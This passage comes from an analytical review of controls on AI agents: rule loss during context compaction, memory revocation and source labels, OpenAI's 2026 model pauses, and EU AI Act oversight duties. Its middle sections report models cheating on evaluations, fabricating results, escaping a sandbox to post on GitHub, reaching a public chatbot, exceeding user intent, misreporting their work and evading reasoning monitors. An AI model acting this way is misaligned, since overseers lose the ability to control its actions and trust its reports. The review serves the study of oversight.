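The list did worst on rules about what the agent may do, keeping 88% of them on average. These rules include the ones that prevent unwanted emails and deletions. The extractor also stores an instruction only if it would clearly still apply after the user moved on to something unrelated. Yue's instruction might not qualify, because she gave it as part of one request about one inbox. A looser test would store more instructions like hers but would probably also turn some one-off requests into permanent rules. Wang and colleagues measured only retention and compliance, which wouldn't reveal that mistake.

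Chen proposes a similar remedy called pinning, in which the harness keeps the rules in a protected store, restores them word for word after every compaction and checks that they are still there. With a rule of about 47 tokens pinned, violations fell from 30% to zero. Chen also gave agents requests that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the limit. Agents completed 99% of these with pinning and 90% with the rule in the ordinary conversation. The difference is seven or eight requests out of 84, so pinning may not improve completion, but there is no sign that it reduces it.

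This is fairly strong evidence against the trade-off claim for this control. Restoring the rule takes a few dozen tokens and doesn't remove any tool the agent needs for permitted work. But Chen's result depends on the harness having a clear rule to pin, which it lacks when someone never states a preference explicitly.

Many operators can get much of the benefit by putting rules in the system message, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which many harnesses leave out of compaction. In a separate test of organisation-specific rules, Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, but a 50-point increase when the same rule came from the user during the conversation. A company can put its email policy in the system message in advance. Someone who thinks of a restriction halfway through a task usually can't add it there, and has to rely on the harness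 to store it or repeat it after each compaction. Rules that should last beyond the session also need long-term memory.

Storing the rules doesn't correct mistakes elsewhere in the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for permissions and restrictions that summaries had added without any basis in the record. With two small open-weight models, false restrictions appeared in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries and false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. These are probably underestimates, because the reviewers read only summaries that a program had flagged. In one case, a person approved renaming something and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary recorded only the approval. Chu continued the task from that summary four times, and the agent went ahead with the renaming in two of those runs.

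When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although Chu hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Adding the correct permissions after a summary with a planted false approval was only partly effective, because the agent sometimes acted on the false approval instead. For actions that are hard to undo, it would be safer for the harness to keep the record of approvals itself and check it before running the command.

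## Long-term memory that can be inspected and corrected

An agent saves information it will need in later sessions to its *long-term memory*, a store outside its working text from which it can retrieve entries. Much of this information is about the user, such as where they live or how they like reports written. A wrong entry can affect tasks months later, when nobody remembers the conversation it came from.

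A shopping assistant might store its user's delivery address in long-term memory. A model reads the conversation and turns it into short entries such as "The user lives at 12 Elm Street", a step called *consolidation*. When a new request arrives, the harness searches the store and adds the few best matches to the agent's working text. An update adds a new entry and may replace an old one. Deleting an entry does not always remove the fact, which can survive in summaries or other entries that the agent built from that entry. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting, recovering or deleting it.

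### One address in three stores

An *append-only* store keeps every entry available for retrieval. A store with *revocation* moves an entry out of normal retrieval and into an archive when newer evidence contradicts it. A third design records each entry's source and its authority, meaning what the agent may do based on that entry.

In this invented example, the user moves house, and a courier's email later lists a wrong address.

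| Event | Append-only | Revocation | Source and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: the user gives Elm Street | Active | Active | Stated by the user |
| March: the user reports moving to Harbour Road | Both addresses active | Elm Street moves to the archive | Both addresses stated by the user |
| May: a courier's email lists Mill Lane | All three active | Mill Lane may displace Harbour Road | Mill Lane marked as unconfirmed |
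| June: the user orders a lamp | It could go to any of the three | It could go to Mill Lane | It could still go to Elm Street |

This user needs both revocation, which handles facts that have changed, and authority labels, which handle claims the user never made. A store that combined them would let Harbour Road replace Elm Street, because both came from the user, but would require confirmation before a courier's email could replace either.

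### Why completed tasks reveal little about a memory

An old address in the agent's memory causes no trouble while the user types the new one into every order. Once the user stops, parcels may go to the old address.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, measured how much an agent's task success can differ from the quality of its memory. They simulated 50 users, each with 31 hidden characteristics such as skills, past experiences and preferences about how to receive help. Each user brought the agent 31 ordinary tasks that could indirectly reveal these characteristics. One user, for example, asked whether to pay off a loan early, and the follow-up messages showed a strong preference for keeping cash in reserve. Afterwards, one model tried to reconstruct each characteristic from the agent's memory, and another graded each reconstruction from 0 to 1.

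| Memory | Tasks completed, of 1,550 | Recovery from the whole store | Recovery from the five best matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,549 | 0 | – |
| Full transcript | 1,549 | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| Linked notes (A-Mem) | 1,549 | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 1,548 | 0.613 | 0.473 |

The agent without memory did as well as the others because each conversation contained everything the task required. Completion scores therefore couldn't distinguish a good memory from a bad one, or from none. They also wouldn't show whether an owner could look up what the agent believed about them.

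The transcript store kept every turn word for word, so its recovery score must have fallen short of 1 either because the user never revealed some characteristics or because the model reading the transcript failed to infer them. The two condensed stores scored almost the same as the transcript store, so they seem to have lost little by condensing. Retrieval was a clearer problem, since scores fell by 0.07 to 0.14 when the model saw only the five entries that the system's own search returned. An owner who reads the whole store may therefore find facts that the agent would miss.

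Keeping more text can also make a store harder to inspect. A fifth system, Mem-T, stored about 478,000 characters per user, more than ten times as many as Mem0. The store was too large for the reading model's context window, and recovery from it was only 0.13.

Task completion was so high partly because these tasks didn't depend on earlier sessions. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, tested questions that did, giving agents up to nine weeks of invented chats and emails and then asking about the user's life. The agent answered about 16% of questions correctly without memory and 69% to 93% with it, depending on the memory design and the length of the history. This test measures only whether the answers are right. An owner who wants to correct an entry also needs to know where it came from, whether it is still active and what else the agent derived from it, and neither Spencer nor Ma and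 colleagues scored those things.

### When a stored fact stops being true

Shah and Kathrotia cite two experiments that seem to show that better control over memory improves an agent's work. In the first, agents with append-only memory did worse than agents with no memory once facts reversed, while revoking contradicted entries kept accuracy high.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that gives each entry a key for its subject, such as "delivery address", and a value, such as "Elm Street". The system counts later observations that support or contradict the value. If too many recent ones contradict it, the system revokes the entry, though new evidence can make it active again.

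An outdated memory entry can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory at all. If the agent retrieves the entry with probability *x* and then follows it with probability *y*, the entry causes errors in at least *xy* of tasks. Memory does net harm when *xy* exceeds *b*, the gain from the entries that are still correct. Suppose the assistant retrieves the old Elm Street address for 60% of orders and uses it for half of those. Then 30% of parcels go to the wrong address, and the rest of the memory would have to prevent failures in more than 30% of orders for memory to help overall.

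The table shows the percentage of correct results. The first three rows cover only the period after the facts had reversed.

| Test | No memory | Append-only | Newest entry replaces the old | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool, simulated | 30.9 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 95.0 |
| Choosing a tool, real files | 29.8 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 95.0 |
| Following user preferences | 83.7 | 13.8 | – | 87.2 |
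| Answering factual questions | – | 58.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

In the first two tests, a tool that had been working failed without warning. An agent with no memory sometimes found the new tool by chance, whereas an append-only memory kept pointing to the old one. Simply replacing old entries with new ones didn't help because the memory stored only successes, so repeated failures never produced an entry to replace the outdated one.

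The 95% was measured with fixed programs that acted on the retrieved entry, so it reflects what the memory rule can do under ideal conditions. A language model might ignore a correct entry or notice an outdated one. Only the factual questions used a language model, and on those, revocation did no better than replacing the old entry with the newest. Those questions are closer to the case of a user who announces a move. Revocation would be more useful if the user said nothing and parcels started coming back, although a few deliveries would have to fail first.

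The preference test used a version that also checked new entries before activating them. Over the whole test, its results were indistinguishable from those of an agent with no memory. Revocation therefore repaired the damage from outdated preferences but did not make the memory useful.

The size of the gain also depends on how often facts change. In the simulated tool test, revocation outperformed the append-only store by 74 percentage points after the reversal, but by only 17 points over the whole test, because the append-only store did well while its entries were still true. Revocation improves both control and performance compared with keeping every entry active, as long as the system can tell which entries concern the same thing.

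### When a memory loses its source

The second finding that Shah and Kathrotia cite comes from *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, consolidation dropped restrictions on how a memory could be used. An authority label eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations. In one pair, the user asks about a cancellation policy. In the first conversation, the user mentions that their home city is Asterhaven. In the second, a tool returns a third party's report that the user lives there, which the user never confirms. Consolidation can reduce both conversations to the same memory entry, "The user's home city is Asterhaven". A later task needs the user's home city, but the agent is allowed to use the entry only if the user stated the city themselves.

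The 49 combinations paired seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from products such as Mem0 and Letta, with seven models. Each combination handled 350 unconfirmed cases, and 48 of the 49 lost the restriction in at least one. The remaining combination stored none of the unconfirmed claims. On average, a combination lost the restriction in 17.8% of cases, with rates among the 48 ranging from 2.6% to 44.3%. The writers left out 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims and stored only 8.2% with the source intact, so an unconfirmed claim that was stored lost its restriction about two times in three.

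To test the labels alone, the researchers gave seven models the stored entry directly.

| What the agent received | Acted on an unconfirmed claim | Acted correctly on a confirmed claim |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
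| The bare claim, always labelled as unconfirmed | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Without a label, the models acted on both kinds of claim about equally often, since the text was the same. Mentioning the source in words helped a little, and an explicit label with rules for its use helped far more. The last row illustrates the trade-off claim, because labelling every memory as doubtful stopped nearly all the useful work along with the unauthorised actions. Accurate labels avoided this loss and slightly increased correct actions.

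Labels eliminated unauthorised actions only in a test of one full system, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and acted on them, and Qwen3.7-Max identified each entry's source. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while correct actions on confirmed claims went from 139 to 140. The 350 cases came from only 50 conversations, so a true rate of a few per cent is still possible. Other models would probably do worse, since GPT-5.4 mini still acted on 33.1% of unconfirmed claims when given bare claims with correct labels.

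If performance means completing authorised tasks, the full-system test shows more control with no measurable loss of performance, which is evidence against the trade-off claim but isn't a performance gain. If it also means leaving a customer's profile alone until the customer confirms a change, the labelled agent performed better, as the component claim predicts. Neither experiment tests the precondition claim, because programs and models did all the revoking and labelling. The results don't show whether people can find and correct a wrong entry, or whether they would delegate more if they could.

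### What these controls cost

Storage and processing needs are small. In tests by Shah and Kathrotia, a record of a memory's source, label and any entries it replaced took about 500 bytes, so a million records would fill about half a gigabyte. Writing one typically took about 15 microseconds. Revocation shortens the list that the agent searches, but it doesn't save space because the archive keeps the old entries. When Zhou and colleagues tested a million updates, every 1,000 updates took about half a millisecond with revocation and about a tenth of a millisecond in an append-only store. Looking up a key took under a microsecond with revocation, compared with four milliseconds for a scan of the append-only store.

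The 15 microseconds don't include labeling, which takes longer because a model has to reread the conversation and find the message that supports each entry. In Spencer's test, a two-stage writer made about half as many errors as a single-call writer but used roughly 4.6 times as many tokens. The extra tokens may be worthwhile, since the agents wrongly answered 24% of questions about badly recorded facts and under 2% of those about well-recorded ones. But better writing might not remove the whole difference, because facts that are hard to record may also be hard to answer questions about.

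Labelling errors were rare in the full-system test by Zhan and colleagues. Of 4,453 memories, 0.6% (about 27) were given too much authority and 0.7% (about 31) too little. Too little authority might only lead to an unnecessary question, while too much could let the agent act on something the user never said. The labels followed a simple rule that only the user's own words could authorise an action. An operator with a trusted address book would have to decide whether its entries could also authorise actions, and excluding them would mean more questions for the user.

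Wrongly removing a useful memory is harder to notice. Revocation depends on the key a memory is filed under, so an agent that files a holiday address under "delivery address" may revoke the user's real one. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 5% of the keys in the simulated tool test, accuracy after the reversal fell from 95.0% to 90.8%, and with 20% corrupted it fell to 77.7%. Their system also failed every question in a much longer history, where the append-only store answered 35%. A version without revocation failed them all too, so revocation can't be the cause, but the result limits how far the earlier successes apply.

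A size limit also removes useful facts. Spencer compared a short document, which a model kept within a fixed length, with a larger store that recorded who had made each claim. A person can check the short document more easily, but its accuracy on questions about the earliest material fell from 96% after three weeks to 72% after nine. The larger store's accuracy on these questions rose from 94% to 100%. Over all questions, the short document led by about 5 percentage points at three weeks and trailed by 12 at nine weeks. The test used six invented users and compared complete systems, so recording sources may not have caused the difference.

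A design that built a short summary on top of the larger store scored highest of the memory systems at nine weeks, with 93.2%. An owner could read the summary and consult the full store when something looked wrong. Spencer has since released this design as a software library and so has an interest in its success. With a second grading model, the design scored slightly below an agent that reread the whole history, though rereading cost about twice as much per question.

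Spencer recommends archiving replaced entries instead of erasing them, and including the old value in the new entry, as in "Harbour Road, moved from Elm Street in March". With this wording, agents answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly, compared with 72 when the store held separate dated versions. But one system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and later replaced it with a passing cold. An archive makes that mistake reversible, but the user has to notice it first. The agent's answers may give little warning, because even the most accurate system gave a specific wrong answer in 124 of its 132 errors instead of saying that it didn't know.

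## OpenAI models whose conduct limited their scores and release

During 2026, OpenAI paused, delayed or shelved several models because of how they behaved while working. Similar behavior had already made another OpenAI model's performance hard to measure.

### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test has over 100 coding tasks. They take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

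Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows, for example to see hidden tests. METR's estimate for Sol depended mainly on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

| How METR scores a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
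|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of the three robust. To see how one rule can matter so much, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths and cheats mostly on the long tasks.

| Task length | Honest successes | Runs with cheating | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate if left out | Success rate if cheating succeeds |
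|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% somewhere between four and 16 hours, at roughly six. Excluding the runs with cheating gives a horizon of 16 hours, but the success rate at that length comes from only four runs, and one different result would change it to 25% or 75%. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50%, so the horizon is longer than the longest task and any figure for it is an extrapolation. METR had the same difficulty, because discarding the runs with cheating left it with no data for several informative long tasks.

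As the component claim implies, 11.3 hours is the most relevant figure for a customer who wants the task done as set. It is a less certain measure of what Sol can do, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats.

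METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite acknowledging in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that it had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent. R&D World quotes OpenAI's admission in the same card that the model had sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. At that point, such conduct could lower a model's score without preventing its release.

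### Internal use paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different model, which the company designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had credited it with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it acted against instructions. While working on a public benchmark for training small language models, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it got out of its sandbox and posted them on GitHub, following the benchmark's own rules. It spent an hour finding a way out, a step on which earlier models had given up.

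The run was a success if judged only by its output. The model found a better training method, and six later record entries cite its submission. Persistence helps a model solve hard problems, but it also gives the model more chances to get past a restriction.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, a problem similar to the loss of rules in context compaction, so it trained this model to remember them better. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting a session and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

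Checking each action separately can miss harm caused by several actions together. If an agent moves files to the recycle bin and later empties it, each action is ordinary, but together they delete files the owner may have wanted to keep. When OpenAI's monitor flags a sequence of actions that may be getting around a user's restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

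OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct and that everything they missed was low severity, but it gives no counts. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low severity rating may be partly due to luck.

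After these tests, OpenAI restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. As the precondition claim predicts, staff regained some use of the model once they could supervise it. But OpenAI had both retrained and monitored the model, so the case can't show which change made the difference. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

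### Two pauses in training

In July, OpenAI agents in a security test also broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

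A second reason for caution was Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework.

OpenAI says that the stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts in Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. Fortune also reported that work on customer products continued. The August pause therefore had little effect on customers at first, though it may have delayed their next model.

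OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, though this varies widely between kinds of work. In the net-value formula, this is part of *r*, the cost of supervision. Suppose the computing for a task costs $1, one task in 10,000 involves a harmful action, and the monitor catches half of these actions in time. Monitoring adds 20 cents per task, so it is worth its cost only if a harmful action costs more than $4,000 on average. An agent with access to a company's servers could easily do that much damage, but one that only drafts text probably couldn't.

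The September pause followed another failure of containment. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Under rules OpenAI had published in August, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert had the highest priority, the run continued for about two hours past that limit.

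OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that OpenAI said lasted 11 days, as quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had blocked internet access before resuming, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

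The same report describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### How OpenAI tested whether Astra stays in scope

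OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first version of Astra, shortly before the September pause. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. The company also tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope.

In the main test, agents faced very hard or impossible security tasks, and the researchers planted targets outside the assignment that could serve as shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra still solved some tasks legitimately. In another test, an automated reviewer rejected an action, and the researchers recorded whether the agent stopped, looked for a safer way, or tried to bypass the rejection. Astra never tried to bypass it.

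OpenAI uses these results to sell the model on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, telling customers that they "can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". This is close to the precondition claim, although OpenAI doesn't report whether customers did delegate more. The page gives 48% for Sol, while the earlier post gives 56%, perhaps because the figures cover different sets of tests.

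The page also includes evidence against the trade-off claim. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for Sol. Astra also stayed in scope more reliably. The two models were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show that better conduct helped Astra's score, only that conduct and performance can improve together.

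The result of zero needs some caution because OpenAI's two posts don't state how many tests lie behind it. Zero violations in 50 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. In a broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra was still flagged for more serious misconduct, though about half as often as Sol. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised. How well a model stays in scope evidently depends on the situation.

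In June, METR had taken some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra's system card records a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning. This decline makes good test results harder to trust, though it doesn't show that Astra was hiding anything.

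OpenAI released Astra with monitoring of all its tool use, and warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI expected false alarms especially on long-running tasks, so at least some users would get less done because of the monitoring.

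### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said this was not the model involved in the September incident. Most of the published detail comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to The Wall Street Journal. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relays the interview, the model fell short on staying within scope and authorisation, and on telling users accurately what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

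The model had meanwhile become better at complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles, and that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

Suppose an agent tidying a desktop can't open one folder because the owner locked it on purpose. A lazy agent gives up on the whole job. A useful one retries, or sorts everything else and reports the problem. An overly persistent agent might find an administrator's password and use it to open the folder. Training that rewards an agent for overcoming obstacles could encourage both retrying and using the password, unless it also teaches the agent to recognise which obstacles are deliberate limits.

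This is some of the best evidence for a trade-off between control and performance, because the person responsible for safety in the release decision described one in the company's own model. However, this trade-off arises in training, and it differs from the loss of completed tasks when an operator removes a tool. Control and performance also both improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so better training seems able to reduce the problem. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression while it continued to refine the underlying model.

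GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented it as its most capable model for complex professional work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those of agents at work. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

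OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of that reporting. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have relied on its expanded monitoring to contain it. Scope may also have been the deciding problem in September, and reporting a secondary one. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without comparable scores for GPT-6.1.

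### How much weight scope had in the decisions

These decisions support the precondition claim in the sense that control was a condition of use. OpenAI chose not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers got no benefit from its better performance on complex tasks. The next version reached customers once it was about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

But OpenAI has not applied this condition consistently. It released GPT-5.6 even though that model went beyond users' intent more than its predecessor had, a complaint also made about GPT-6.1 Astra. One defence is that the acceptable rate of misconduct should fall as capability rises, because a more capable model can do more damage when it leaves its scope. In the net-value formula, a larger *L* requires a smaller *h*. GPT-5.6 was below the critical level for cybersecurity and Astra was at it, so a stricter standard in September would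 make sense. But OpenAI hasn't published a numerical threshold, and its decisions would also fit a standard that it adjusted to circumstances.

Those circumstances included political pressure. In August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, described growing efforts by US lawmakers to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked OpenAI's August changes to increased scrutiny of frontier laboratories. By late September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for slower development, and releasing a model with known scope problems would have been embarrassing. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic had seen no need to slow down while its own safeguards held, so developers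 under similar scrutiny could reach different decisions.

OpenAI had commercial reasons both to launch and to wait. It gave up an October launch, announced the day before its developer conference, and presumably some revenue. But it was also competing with Anthropic for business customers, who might avoid an agent with a reputation for exceeding its authority. By November, Anthropic was days from its stock market debut and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so both had reasons to show new products. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* notes that the cyber capabilities in GPT-6.2, which was on open sale, were comparable to those OpenAI had restricted to vetted teams two weeks earlier. OpenAI's list of system cards, *Deployment safety*, includes a GPT-6.1 Terra that autumn, so the company had not stopped releasing models in the meantime.

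These pressures can be consistent with the claim that control is a precondition. If customers and lawmakers won't tolerate an agent that exceeds its scope, control is a condition of using it, whatever the developer would have preferred. But the pressures make it harder to predict what OpenAI will do when they ease or a rival pulls ahead. Nearly all the evidence about the models' conduct comes from OpenAI, which ran most of the tests and chose which results to publish. Outsiders could check the next decision more easily if the company published its limit on out-of-scope actions before testing a model, then released the results whether or not the model passed.

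## Whether regulating agents holds back their use

OpenAI set its own standard for how well a model had to stay in scope before release, and it could change that standard at any time. A law takes part of that decision away from developers. People disagree about whether this discourages or encourages the use of agents. The European Union's AI Act is a useful test case because it includes requirements for logging, human oversight and stopping a system.

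Nobody can observe the effect of these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a key reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late.

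### Logs, overseers and a way to stop

Most of the Act's duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some fall on the *provider*, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and others on the *deployer*, which uses it. For example, an employer might buy an agent to screen job applications. The agent reads each one, compares it with the job description, writes an assessment and emails the people it rejects. Four articles cover the controls on such an agent.

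| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign capable overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

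The logging rule, published in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires the system to be able to record events that help people identify risks, monitor its operation and notice substantial changes to it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include when each use began and ended and who verified the result. The hiring agent's log could therefore arguably comply without recording who approved a rejection. Shah and Kathrotia found that agent logs rarely include approvals.

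According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the duty to keep logs depends on who controls them. If the hiring agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider may control them. An agent that makes 300 tool calls an hour for eight hours a day would produce about 300,000 records in six months of working days. These would be cheap to store but too many for anyone to read in full.

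The oversight rule is more demanding. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse a result, and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The provider has to help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

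The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer has reason to think that the agent may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap in this arrangement because, as they read it, the provider must specify oversight measures but the deployer is not obliged to implement them. The text can also be read more strictly. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Article 26 preserves their freedom to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that they are expected to implement those measures.

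Either way, an employer would need evidence that someone really oversees the agent. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart isn't enough and recommends a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

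### Which agents the duties cover

Whether an agent counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. The Act lists eight areas where an agent can be high-risk, including education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. An agent can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product.

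Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category because writing software isn't a listed use. This excludes a large share of current agent use, since nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample were for software engineering. When the European Commission adds uses to the list, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can reverse its results. It can add uses only within the list's eight areas, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Commission therefore couldn't use this power to make coding in general high-risk, even though coding agents have deleted production databases.

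The same text places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who lets an agent tidy a desktop or sort a private inbox doesn't have to keep logs or appoint an overseer.

A system in one of the listed areas may still not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. An agent that sorts applications by date might be exempt, but the screening agent almost certainly wouldn't be, because listed systems that profile people are always high-risk. A provider that considers a listed system exempt has to document its reasons and register the system.

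General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same agent can book a meeting room and rank job applicants. Draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, would treat such an agent as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the rest of the material indicated that those uses were feasible and foreseeable. If an employer makes an agent high-risk by changing its intended purpose, the employer legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

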